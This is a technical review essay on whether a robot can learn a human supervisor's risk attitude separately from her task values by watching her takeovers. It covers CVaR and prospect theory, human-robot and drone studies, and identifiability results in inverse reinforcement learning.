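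| Choice | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CPT, standard parameters | Most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a $500 ticket, or a late fine | stop | stop | stopped |
| 20% chance of 105 points, or 20 for certain | take the 20 | gamble | took the 20 |
| 5% chance of 25 points, or 2 for certain | take the 2 | gamble | gambled |
| 5% chance of losing 10, or a smaller safe reward | play safe | play safe | played safe |

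Each model correctly predicts three of the four results. The row that favours CPT is important because under CVaR a long shot's value cannot exceed its average, whatever the α. But it is also the weakest of the four results. If all 17 players had chosen by tossing a coin, there would have been about a 7 per cent chance that 12 or more gambled. The players were also in a hurry, and may have been drawn to the 25 because it stands out on a crowded map.

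In all these three studies, people chose for themselves. The driver was at the wheel and the builder earned the points, so their choices do not show how much risk either would accept from a machine.

### Guarding against a robot's mistakes

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a task closer to supervision. Ten people held the handle of a robot that was supposed to carry it 25 centimetres to a target, but on some trials the robot pushed the handle sideways instead. A screen showed the probability of a push, from 10 to 90 per cent. Before each trial, people could either relax and trust the robot or press to the right to cancel a possible push. Pressing took effort because the researchers set the push at 80 per cent of the force each person could comfortably hold for three seconds.

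Five people pressed nearly all the time, whatever the screen showed. The other five pressed more as the probability rose. At 10 per cent they typically pressed on fewer than a tenth of trials, and at 90 per cent most of them pressed on more than nine tenths. Lin and colleagues call this broadly consistent with CPT. However, CPT usually assumes that people give rare events too much weight, which is the opposite distortion.

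Comparing how often people press with the displayed probability is misleading, because a person who weighs the odds correctly has no reason to press on exactly 10 per cent of trials when the chance of a push is 10 per cent. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1, and the effort of pressing −1. Pressing is then better on average whenever the probability of a push exceeds 0.5. A risk-neutral person with a Boltzmann coefficient of 5 would show the same pattern without distorting the probabilities, pressing on about 2 per cent of trials when the chance is 10 per cent and about 98 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

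The fitted curves do not establish whether people choose as cumulative prospect theory (CPT) predicts. Of the five people who responded to the odds, three had curves with the usual CPT shape and two had curves with the reverse shape. The estimates also changed a lot when the fitting started from different values. A logistic regression with two parameters described the choices about as well as CPT did with four.

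The people who always pressed are just as hard to classify. Lin and colleagues describe them as strongly risk-averse, but the fitted model accounts for their choices with an effort cost close to zero. One person reported caring only about success, which is a task preference, and another trusted their own hands more than the robot, which is a belief. Neither requires risk aversion.

### Approving a drone's request

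In *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory* (de Souza, Chanel and colleagues, 2020), the participants had a fuller supervisory role, with twenty graduate students overseeing three simulated drones. In one scenario the drones delivered first-aid kits to earthquake victims, and in the other they collected rocks on Mars. When a drone found something, it asked whether to use one of eight kits or containers, and the operator had ten seconds to answer yes or no.

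The researchers varied the wording of a drone's report, which might give a 60 per cent chance that the kit would be useful or a 40 per cent chance that it would be wasted. The two reports mean the same, so neither an average nor CVaR can explain why people would answer them differently. Prospect theory can, because the wording may shift the reference point.

Across 1,982 decisions, operators said yes more often after the positive wording. The effect was small. An operator equally likely to say yes or no after the negative wording would have about a 56 per cent chance of saying yes after the positive wording. In the fitted curves for the kits, operators switched from no to yes at a 36 per cent chance of success with the positive wording and 38 per cent with the negative. For the rocks, they switched at 40 and 46 per cent.

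A larger difference was that answers depended less on the odds when the wording was negative. Confusion may partly explain this, because some operators said that at first they had looked only at the number and missed that there were two wordings. Someone who mistakes a 40 per cent chance of waste for a 40 per cent chance of success will refuse good odds and accept bad ones.

A model built on prospect theory correctly predicted about 82 per cent of the answers that de Souza and colleagues had set aside for testing. Always guessing yes would have been right for 65 per cent of the kit questions and 55 per cent of the rock questions. When the chance of success was between 40 and 60 per cent, though, the model predicted yes for almost every kit question and was right 76 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing yes. For rock questions in the same range, it was right 72 per cent of the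 time, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing yes. De Souza and colleagues did not compare the model with one that used only the odds, so it is not known how much prospect theory contributed to its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues studied drivers who receive advice from an automated car. They did not fit prospect theory to their data either, but some of their results are relevant to it. In all three driving situations, people rated the best outcome further above zero than they rated the worst below it. Loss aversion suggests the reverse, although people were rating outcomes rather than choosing between them.

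The other result is more favourable to CPT. When the car was right 99 per cent of the time, following its advice was always better on average, yet drivers followed it less than 99 per cent of the time. They may have given too much weight to the rare error, as CPT predicts, but they may also have pressed the wrong key now and then.

### Does caution carry over from one task to another?

A supervisor's risk attitude, measured with a few lottery questions, can predict her takeovers only if people are similarly cautious in different tasks, and the evidence tends to count against this.

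Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. The measures included questionnaires about attitudes, questions about habits such as smoking, and tasks such as choosing lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon. Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with the attitude questionnaires. If lotteries and takeovers are related as weakly as two of these tasks, a supervisor's lottery choices would account for less than 1 per cent of the differences in takeovers between supervisors.

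The questionnaires, however, shared a general factor that also appeared in reports of real-life risk taking. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, their scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores, compared with an average of 0.46 for the individual tasks. A stable trait therefore seems to exist, but it explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks. Questionnaire scores also rank people without providing a value of α or a weighting curve that a robot could use.

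Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed the gap in a larger review, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined data on risk taking from 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of self-reported attitudes at 0.61 and of behavioural tasks at 0.25, where 1 would mean no random error. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed, which suggests that random error in the tasks is not the main reason for the weak agreement.

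CPT has the same problem, even though it uses several parameters. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) compared six ways of measuring risk preference in 1,507 people. They found that a person's CPT parameters were inconsistent across methods, partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. If a supervisor compares probabilities in a lottery but watches the robot's grip in the kitchen, we have little reason to expect the same parameters in both.

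Frey and colleagues did find a factor common to tasks in which people choose between lotteries with stated odds, although it was less stable than the general factor. A modeller who wants to predict takeovers should therefore measure caution in takeovers or in very similar tasks.

A supervisor also has to learn the odds as she goes, which lotteries don't usually require. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a balloon game in which players had to do the same. Each pump earned 10 points, but if the balloon burst, the player lost everything earned in that round. Pumping once more is a little like leaving the robot alone for another second.

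The best plan was to stop at 64 pumps per balloon, but 23 students averaged 29. This gap may overstate their risk aversion, because nobody had told them the odds and the average includes the quarter of balloons that burst before the student chose to stop. In the fitted model, the more cautious half of the students gave more weight to whether the balloon had burst at the same point in the previous round. A supervisor who has just seen a cup fall may likewise take over early for a while, and a robot that had observed her only during that time would overestimate her lasting caution.

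### Decisions in a hurry

Lottery studies usually give people time to think, while a supervisor may have a second or two to decide. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a meta-analysis of 213 results from 83 papers, found less risk taking under time pressure in 61.5 per cent of the effects and more in 38.5 per cent.

Takeovers mostly concern losses, and two experimental papers report opposite effects of time pressure on choices about losses. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) asked about 1,700 people to choose between a certain amount and an even chance of a larger one. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, and others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. With losses, the hurried group gambled 53 per cent of the time and the delayed group 46 per cent. With gains, the hurried group gambled less. Time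 pressure thus seemed to strengthen the pattern prospect theory describes. But *Tempus Fugit* found that time pressure made people more risk-averse about losses and had no effect on gains.

The comparison groups may explain part of the conflict. In one of their four experiments, Kirchler and colleagues added a group with no time rule. It gambled on losses about 45 per cent of the time, as often as the hurried group, while the delayed group did so 40 per cent of the time. The forced wait, rather than the seven-second limit, had changed people's choices. *Tempus Fugit* used a shorter limit of four seconds and compared hurried people with people who were free to take their time.

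Many takeovers allow less time than either limit. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, describes an experiment in which people were risk-averse with one second to decide and risk-neutral with three or five. If supervisors react the same way, a robot that learned from their emergency takeovers would overestimate how cautious they are when they have time to think.

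Kirchler and colleagues estimated noise and risk attitude separately and found that hurried choices are also noisier. If a learner uses the same noise level for choices at every speed, hasty errors could look like a change in risk attitude. In a small follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, eight drivers had up to two and a half seconds for each decision. They achieved 29 per cent of the best possible score without a warning sound, and 79 per cent when three beeps came before the decisions that people usually got wrong. The beeps carried no information about the danger, so poor attention probably caused many of the mistakes made without them.

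### Harm to other people

Most measures of risk attitude use small amounts of money that people win or lose themselves, but a supervisor may be protecting a patient or a pedestrian. Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* that people are typically more risk-averse and make worse decisions when the possible outcomes stir strong emotions. An α fitted to lotteries could therefore be too high for a supervisor who fears hurting someone.

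The drone experiment gives limited evidence about how people choose on behalf of others. Operators said yes somewhat more often when the drones were helping earthquake victims than when they were collecting rocks, though the difference was only marginally significant. It is unclear whether saying yes was the cautious answer, because releasing a kit risks wasting it and holding it back risks leaving a victim without help. De Souza and colleagues cite research in which people respond differently when they decide for others, but they did not test this directly, since no operator made the same decision on their own behalf.

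The participants in these experiments also didn't have to answer for accidents. The drone operators never learned how many victims they had helped, and the drivers never saw whether their decision had caused a collision. At work, a supervisor might be asked why she let the robot continue, which would make her take over sooner, or she might get complaints that she keeps interrupting it, which would make her take over later, even if she felt the same about a broken glass.

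## Can a supervisor's caution be told apart from caring more about the task?

We usually cannot tell a supervisor's caution apart from caring more about the task using takeovers alone. In the kitchen, a cautious supervisor who values the glass at 100 can leave exactly the same record as a risk-neutral supervisor who values it at 500. The two behave alike in every situation that a reasonably competent robot creates, so the supervisor's risk attitude is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

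### Two supervisors with the same record

Suppose the robot drops a glass worth L with probability p, and nothing is lost otherwise. CVaR at level α is the lowest value that its formula gives for any ν. For ν between 0 and L, the formula gives

pL/α + ν(1 − p/α).

When p is below α, the bracket is positive, so ν = 0 gives the smallest value. When p is above α, the bracket is negative and ν = L gives the smallest value. No ν outside this range does better. Hence

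CVaR_α = pL/α if p ≤ α, and L if p > α.

While p stays at or below α, L and α affect the supervisor's choices only through the ratio L/α. With L = 100 and α = 0.2, the cautious supervisor assigns the robot's course a loss of 500p, as does a risk-neutral supervisor who values the glass at 500. If both count a takeover as a loss of 3, they prefer to take over once p exceeds 0.006, and if their choices are equally noisy, they take over equally often at every p up to 0.2. The same record would fit a value of 250 with α = 0.5, or a value of 20 with α = 0.04.

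The two supervisors value the risk differently when p is above 0.2. At p = 0.3, the cautious one counts it as 100 and the risk-neutral one as 150. But few owners would keep letting a robot carry glasses if it dropped three in ten. Even if they did, takeovers would hardly reveal the difference, because 100 and 150 are so far above 3 that both supervisors would step in practically every time. They would choose differently only if avoiding the risk counted as a loss of between 100 and 150.

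The equivalence also holds when there are several ways to cause damage. If the robot may chip the glass or spill the water as well as drop it, CVaR is still the average loss divided by α, as long as the total probability of any loss is at most α. With α = 0.2, a learner that assumes risk neutrality would therefore overvalue glasses, jugs and plates alike by a factor of five. Their relative values would still be right, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Only costs that are sure to be incurred, such as the effort of a takeover, would keep their true size.

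Other kinds of risk attitude are easier to detect from a supervisor's choices. Suppose the learner estimates the value of the glass by finding the largest certain loss that the supervisor would accept to avoid the gamble, then dividing it by the probability of a drop. For a glass that is really worth 100, the learner would get the following estimates.

| How the supervisor weighs risk | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
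|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected utility, k = 0.01 | 169 | 159 | 148 | 124 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| CPT | 214 | 134 | 107 | 82 |

If the supervisor chooses as CPT predicts, the inferred value halves as the robot's drop probability rises from 2 to 20 per cent, and an attentive modeller would notice that the assumption of risk neutrality was wrong. With expected utility, the drift is slight and noise could easily hide it. With CVaR, there is no drift in this range, so more data would make the learner more confident of the wrong value. If the drop probability never changes, the learner cannot rule out any of the four models.

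### Effort, beliefs and noise

A high value for the glass is only one of the things besides caution that could explain a takeover. Each supervisor in this table has a different reason to take over. "Noise" is σ in the takeover rule.

| Supervisor | Value of the glass | Chance of a drop, in her view | Effort of a takeover | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (CVaR, α = 0.2) | 100 | p | 3 | 5 |
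| Values the glass more | 500 | p | 3 | 5 |
| Pessimistic | 100 | 5p | 3 | 5 |
| Finds takeovers easy | 100 | p | 0.6 | 1 |

For p up to 0.2, all four take over with probability Φ(100p − 0.6), which is 27 per cent when the robot never drops anything (p = 0), 66 per cent at p = 0.01 and 92 per cent at p = 0.02.

The pessimist is even harder to distinguish from the cautious supervisor than someone who values the glass at 500. If the pessimist multiplies the probability of a drop by five, treating a drop as certain once p reaches 0.2, she matches the cautious supervisor at every p, even with a very bad robot, because CVaR at α = 0.2 weights the probability in the same way.

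The supervisor who finds takeovers easy is easier to identify, because she matches the others only because her choices are also less noisy. If a modeller knew that the noise was 5 for everyone, the frequency of her takeovers would distinguish her, since it would rise more slowly with p. But modellers seldom know the noise, and in both MILE and the driving game they fixed it in advance.

When p never varies, almost any degree of caution can fit the same takeover rate, given the right amount of noise. A supervisor who takes over 92 per cent of the time at p = 0.02 may have α = 0.2 and a noise of 5, or α = 0.5 and a noise of 0.7. In the second case she counts the robot's course as 4, only slightly worse than the takeover, but she acts on that small difference almost every time.

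Adding noise to utilities causes a stranger problem. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that the most common statistical models in economics can predict that a more risk-averse person will choose the risky option more often. In their example, a person can take $5 for certain or a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard family of utility curves with a risk-aversion coefficient ω, and the gamble is the better option when ω is below 0.19. They then apply the logit rule, which is Boltzmann choice with utilities in place of average rewards.

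As ω rises from zero, the predicted chance of gambling falls to about 22 per cent at ω = 0.75, then climbs to 33 per cent at ω = 2 and 39 per cent at ω = 3. It climbs because the formula shrinks all utilities towards zero as ω grows. The difference between the two options shrinks too, so noise has more influence on the choice and the predicted chance approaches 50 per cent. Someone who gambles a third of the time could have an ω of about 0.32 or of 2, and repeating the same choice any number of times would not show which.

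The same thing can happen with the glass. Suppose the modeller describes each outcome by how much the supervisor has left out of 100: 100 if the glass arrives safely, 0 if it breaks, and 97 if she takes over. With exponential utility in its usual form for gains, (1 − exp(−ωm))/ω for an amount m, and a Boltzmann coefficient of 1, a risk-neutral supervisor takes over with probability 0.27. As ω increases, this probability peaks at 0.62 when ω is about 0.027, then falls to 0.55 at ω = 0.1. It is also 0.55 at ω = 0.011. The model therefore predicts the same behaviour for both supervisors, although the one with ω = 0.011 finds the robot's course as bad as a certain loss of 3.6 and the one with ω = 0.1 finds it as bad as a certain loss of 61.

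Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, with the two most popular families of utility curves, this reversal always occurs once risk aversion is high enough, for any pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone. The reversal also limits how much risk aversion a modeller can estimate from a given pair. Apesteguia and Ballester propose adding the noise to the risk-aversion coefficient instead. In the kitchen, the supervisor's risk aversion would vary from day to day, and she would take over whenever it was above the tipping point for this glass. A supervisor who was more risk-averse on average would then always take over more often.

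The choice of model changes the estimates from real data. For 253 people in an earlier lottery experiment, the estimated average risk-aversion coefficient was 0.66 under the usual model and 0.75 under the alternative. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Takeover models can also avoid the reversal by converting each course of action into an equivalent certain loss before adding noise, since that loss grows steadily with risk aversion.

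Under CPT, when every outcome is a loss, as with the plastic tubs, a learner cannot tell whether the supervisor hates losses or merely chooses consistently. Without noise, the loss-aversion factor λ cancels out and has no effect on the choice. With Boltzmann noise, λ multiplies the difference between the two options, just as the reliability coefficient does. For the glass, λ = 2.25 with a coefficient of 1 gives a takeover probability of 0.90, and so does λ = 1 with a coefficient of 2.25. A record of takeovers to prevent damage usually contains only losses, so λ is one of the hardest parameters of prospect theory to learn from it.

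### Costs and caution, multiplied together

Demonstrations contain more detail than takeovers, and Singh and colleagues examined whether that is enough to recover the costs and the risk envelope together.

The supervisor who carries a tray past a door shows the difficulty. She walks at 3 km/h, as if the door opened with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1, but she counts as cautious only if lost time and spills have equal weight. She would also walk at 3 km/h if she used the true probability and gave spills three times the weight of lost time. Her speed depends only on

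(probability that the door opens × weight on spills) / (probability that it stays shut × weight on time),

and this ratio is one third in both cases.

The learner therefore sees probabilities and weights only as products. Singh and colleagues accept this and treat each product as a single unknown. With one unknown for every combination of an outcome and a type of cost, each cut is again a linear program, and the learner can predict actions from the products directly. For the cautious supervisor, with weights scaled to add up to 1, the products are:

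| | Lost time | Spill |
|---|---|---|
| Door stays shut | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Door opens | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If the learner knew this table, it could separate the two factors by summing the rows and columns. The row sums are the probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, and the column sums are the weights, 0.5 and 0.5. This works because the table has rank one, meaning each row is a multiple of the other.

The linear program does not enforce that condition. Her walk fits equally well with a table that has 0.75 for time when the door stays shut, 0.25 for spills when it opens, and zeros elsewhere. Adding up the table's rows and columns gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Combining these probabilities and weights gives a predicted speed of 3.6 km/h, which is not how fast she walked.

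Singh and colleagues can guarantee an exact separation if the learner has recovered the complete set of possible products and every corner of that set has rank one, but they say this does not hold in general. They suggest checking whether the corners are nearly rank one and all give similar weights. In a simulation with three outcomes, three types of cost and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

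It probably helped that every outcome in the simulation involved all three types of cost, so each weight appeared in combination with several probabilities. By contrast, spills in the corridor happen only when the door opens, and glasses in the kitchen break only when the robot drops them. Much real danger is like this, with one feared type of harm that occurs only in the rare bad case. The weight on the harm and the weight on its probability then always appear together.

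### When part of the answer is already known

Suppose the supervisor tells the robot what everything is worth, so it only has to infer her risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli study this easier problem for a person who maximises the average utility of the total reward. They find that the person's behaviour in one environment still fits a set of utility curves rather than a single one.

In the kitchen, a takeover shows only that the supervisor finds a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 worse than a certain loss of 3. Many disutility curves fit that choice, including the exponential curve with k = 0.05 and a curve that leaves losses up to 50 at their actual size and triples each unit beyond 50. These two curves give different predictions when the robot carries a jug worth 15 that it drops 15 per cent of the time. Under the exponential curve, this risk is as bad as a certain loss of 3.1, so the supervisor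 should take over. Under the other curve, it is only as bad as its average loss of 2.25, so she should leave the robot alone.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that such disagreements can arise when either the probabilities or the rewards change. They also construct a case in the original environment where a policy is almost perfect according to one of the curves that fit and clearly bad according to another. A robot that optimises the wrong curve can therefore serve the person poorly even on the task it has watched.

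Their small experiment with people is consistent with this. Fifteen members of their laboratory described what they would do in a five-step task with sums of money at stake. The algorithm that searched for a curve to fit each person worked best with very large step sizes, which Lazzati and Metelli explain partly by the large number of curves that fit. They prove that behaviour in every conceivable environment would determine the curve, but no supervisor provides that. They leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and the risk attitude together.

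What if the learner knows instead that the person is risk-neutral, and has to find only the reward? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that even then behaviour is not enough. They assume that the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action a in each situation s, a probability they write as π(a|s). They also assume that it knows the noise λ and the factor γ by which the person discounts the future. Every reward of the form

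reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v in the next situation)

produces exactly this behaviour, whatever function v the learner chooses. The function v stands for how good it is to be in a situation, and behaviour leaves it open. If the supervisor takes over 92 per cent of the time, the learner knows that she prefers a takeover by about 2.4λ in total. It does not know whether she likes carrying glasses or likes the state of affairs that follows, with the glass in her hands. The reward has one such free number for every situation.

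Cao and colleagues also show that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. This result assumes that the learner has the right model of how the person chooses, which it lacks when the person's risk attitude is unknown.

### Can the data reveal the biases too?

All these methods assume something about how people choose, such as a coherent risk measure or an average of utilities. Without such assumptions, a method would have to infer both what a person wants and where they go wrong in pursuing it from behaviour alone.

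Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot distinguish a supervisor's caution from caring more about the task by observing behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases. For every possible reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces it regardless of the reward.

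A supervisor who keeps rescuing glasses may want them intact and be good at protecting them. She may also want them broken but always choose the worst way to break them, or she may want nothing and grab glasses by reflex. The learner cannot rule out any of these by watching her in more kitchens. A robot cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could do) is at least half of the largest possible under some reward that fits her behaviour.

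Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not favour a sensible account over the last two, which most people would dismiss as absurd. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every account has to reproduce the supervisor's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and the reflex account is barely longer. A realistic account also has to describe her actual biases. The account in which she wants broken glasses is about as simple as the realistic one, because it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner. These arguments depend on which programming languages count as reasonable, which nobody has settled.

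They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about the reward or the planner, which observation cannot supply. Coherence is one such assumption, and it rules out the supervisor who wants broken glasses. No practical method allows arbitrary planners, so the theorem is less worrying for robotics, but the glass example shows that even a little freedom can leave the supervisor's attitude ambiguous. A learner that knows the supervisor uses CVaR, and lacks only L and α, still cannot choose between 100 and 500. A preference for simplicity makes this worse by favouring the risk-neutral account, which fits every takeover equally well with one parameter fewer.

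Attitudes to time cause a similar difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people whose plans change as time passes. In their example, someone pays 1 for a gym membership, planning to exercise at the next step, which takes 16 in effort, and gain a benefit of 30 at the step after that. The person divides each value by 1 at the present step, 2 at the next and 3 at the one after. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After paying, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in such ways, their behaviour does not generally contain enough information to work out which course of action is best for them. A supervisor also makes an effort now to prevent harm later, so impatience could hide some of her caution.

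### What a wrong model does to the inferred reward

A modeller might still hope that assuming risk neutrality gives a roughly correct reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which wrong assumptions about a person's behaviour still lead to an acceptable inferred reward, using two standards. The stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The looser one requires only that the two rewards agree about which policies are best.

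Boltzmann choice meets the stricter standard if the modeller is wrong only about the reliability coefficient. It meets the looser standard if the person's most likely action in every situation is the one that is best on average. A model of perfect choice meets neither standard if the person departs from it at all. So Boltzmann choice is a much safer assumption, but it doesn't cover the cautious supervisor, who takes over 92 per cent of the time at p = 0.02, when letting the robot continue is best on average.

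Being wrong about how likely the person's actions are to lead to each result does more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that, under almost any natural model of behaviour, a learner with this error is no longer guaranteed to identify the best policies correctly. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that even mild errors in these probabilities can make the inferred reward very wrong, though in 2023 they had presumed that small errors would do little harm.

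In the glass example, suppose a risk-neutral supervisor values the glass at 100, believes the robot will drop it with probability 0.03, and finds taking over exactly as good as letting the robot continue. If the learner's estimate of her belief is 0.02, it infers that she values the glass at 150. At 0.01 it infers 300, and at 0.001 it infers 3,000, even though its estimate is never off by more than three percentage points. Supervisors matter most for rare accidents, where a small absolute error in a probability is a large relative error.

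Caution misleads a risk-neutral learner in the same way a mistaken belief does, which is a reason to include risk attitude in the model even if the formula is imperfect. The longer study cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of human behaviour led to smaller errors in the inferred reward.

### Paying for the same caution twice

Suppose a robot has learned from the cautious supervisor's takeovers that the glass is worth 500. A shelf gives way, and the robot can catch either the glass or a vase worth 150. It saves the glass, which the supervisor values at 100, so she is 50 worse off than if it had saved the vase. Her caution should not have affected this choice, but the robot had counted it as part of the glass's value.

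A second error is likely when different people build different parts of the robot. One engineer learns the values with a standard method that assumes risk neutrality. Another knows that the owner is cautious and makes the robot plan with CVaR at α = 0.2. At p = 0.02, the robot then counts the risk to the glass as

0.02 × 500 / 0.2 = 50,

although the supervisor counts it as 10. The value of 500 already contained her caution, and the planner has applied it again. In general, the robot divides the average loss by α², where she divides it by α.

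If the robot could avoid the risk by taking a detour with a guaranteed penalty of 30, it would always do so. The supervisor counts the risk as only 10, so by her reckoning each detour leaves her 20 worse off. She may take over to hurry the robot along. A learner that treats every takeover as a sign of danger would then make the robot even slower.

Assuming too low an α instead makes the learner undervalue the glass. If the robot also plans with that α, the error stays hidden on ordinary carries. With α = 0.04 and a value of 20, the risk at p = 0.02 is 0.02 × 20 / 0.04, which is again 10. But when the shelf gives way, the robot lets the glass fall to save a cup worth 25, because it values the glass at only 20.

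### When the separation does not matter

A robot that planned by averages with the value of 500 would handle uncertain carries exactly as the cautious supervisor wants, at any drop probability up to 0.2. It would also predict her takeovers correctly, even if it became more skilful and its drop probability fell from 0.05 to 0.001. The false account is as useful as the true one for a robot that only carries glasses, or only needs to know when someone will intervene.

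Several formal results support this reply. The convergence theorem of Singh and colleagues guarantees correct predictions without the exact risk envelope. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for the standard models of behaviour, ambiguity about the reward is harmless as long as the robot learns and uses the reward in the same environment. Lazzati and Metelli note that a robot that only has to imitate someone can copy the behaviour without estimating the utility curve.

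The reply holds only while conditions stay the same, and a modeller may not know which conditions matter. Cao and colleagues recall the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do. A model fitted to the old decisions can therefore fail when someone uses it to evaluate a change in circumstances.

In the kitchen example, moving the supervisor's chair can be enough to distinguish easy takeovers from the other explanations. Suppose the four supervisors with identical records sit further away, which adds 5 to the effort of each takeover. At p = 0.02, the cautious supervisor, the pessimist and the one who values the glass at 500 now each take over 66 per cent of the time, while the supervisor who found takeovers easy almost never does. A robot that had attributed the cautious supervisor's record to easy takeovers would expect her to stay seated,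 and would be wrong two times out of three.

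## What observations would separate risk attitude from task preferences?

To tell whether the supervisor is cautious or values the glass more, the learner needs to see choices other than the usual carries, and the most useful first step is to remove the uncertainty. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a person's utility curve has no effect on her behaviour when every action has a fixed result, so choices between certain losses depend only on her task preferences. Once the learner has used those choices to work out how much she values the glass, any extra weight she puts on a risk of losing it must come from her risk attitude or her beliefs.

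### From certain losses to risky ones

Suppose the supervisor has to give up either the glass or €250 of her pay, and one unit of loss equals one euro. She keeps the glass only if she values it at more than 250, so this choice separates a supervisor who values it at 100 from one who values it at 500, even though their takeover records are identical.

The supervisor's choice has to involve amounts. If the learner has observed only that she would rather lose a cup than a glass, and a glass than a vase, it can rank the losses but can't infer how much worse one is than another. Money or minutes provide a scale as long as losses add up, so that losing €50 twice is as bad as losing €100 once. Both options should also be losses. Asking for the price at which she would sell the glass would make her weigh a loss against a gain, and loss aversion would inflate her answer.

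Risky choices can then trace her utility curve. Offer her a certain loss of x or a probability p of losing 100, and raise p until she switches to the certain loss. If d is her disutility, with d(0) = 0, she switches where

d(x) = p × d(100).

For x = 50, a risk-neutral supervisor switches at p = 0.5, while one with exponential disutility and k = 0.01 switches at about 0.38. Repeating the question for other values of x gives the rest of the curve.

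Lazzati and Metelli prove that a person's best behaviour across all environments, meaning all possible probabilities and rewards, determines her utility curve uniquely, provided there are at least three situations, two actions and two steps. The theorem doesn't establish how many environments would be enough in practice, but their simulations suggest that a few extra ones narrow the possibilities. With several environments, their search for a fitting curve could work best with much smaller search steps than with one, which they attribute to fewer curves fitting the behaviour.

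In their experiment, 15 laboratory members said what they would do in the same situation after earning different amounts, and 10 of them changed their answer. A person who is risk-neutral, has exponential utility, or applies CVaR afresh to future outcomes would have no reason to change. Asking the supervisor about the same carry before and after she has lost a jug could therefore rule out all three models if her answer changes. But her reference point may also have moved, as in prospect theory, and the participants' answers were about imaginary money.

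Because Lazzati and Metelli's method needs a known reward, the certain choices would have to come first.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) infer the costs and the risk attitude together. The learner repeatedly sets the probabilities that each action leads to each outcome and observes what the person chooses. It starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk attitude, represented as a weighted mixture of CVaRs. Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two different candidates on the list, there are probabilities under which the two predict different actions.

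The proof requires at least three outcomes that the supervisor values differently. If the glass can only break or survive, any supervisor who prefers it intact picks the option less likely to break it, whatever her risk attitude and however much she values the glass. The kitchen has a third outcome, the takeover, so the theorem applies. Ordinary carries don't separate the candidates because the choice is always between a certain takeover and a small chance of a drop.

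A different choice can separate risk attitude from task preferences without making the robot more dangerous. Instead of deciding whether to take over, the supervisor decides whether to draw a card. If she draws, there is a one in five chance that she has to carry the glass. Otherwise, a colleague who never drops anything carries it and she does nothing. If she doesn't draw, the robot carries the glass, with a drop probability of 0.004. Her chance of having to carry the glass if she draws, and the robot's chance of dropping it if she doesn't, are each a fifth of what they were in the original choice. The table shows how much weight each option has.

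| Supervisor | Certain takeover | 2% chance of a drop | 20% chance of a takeover | 0.4% chance of a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 0.2, values the glass at 100 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Risk-neutral, values the glass at 500 | 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 2 |

In the original choice, both supervisors take over. With the cards, the risk-neutral supervisor draws a card, and the cautious one leaves the glass to the robot. The cautious supervisor judges an option by its worst fifth of cases. A 20 per cent chance of having to carry the glass makes up that whole fifth, so it feels no better to her than a certain takeover.

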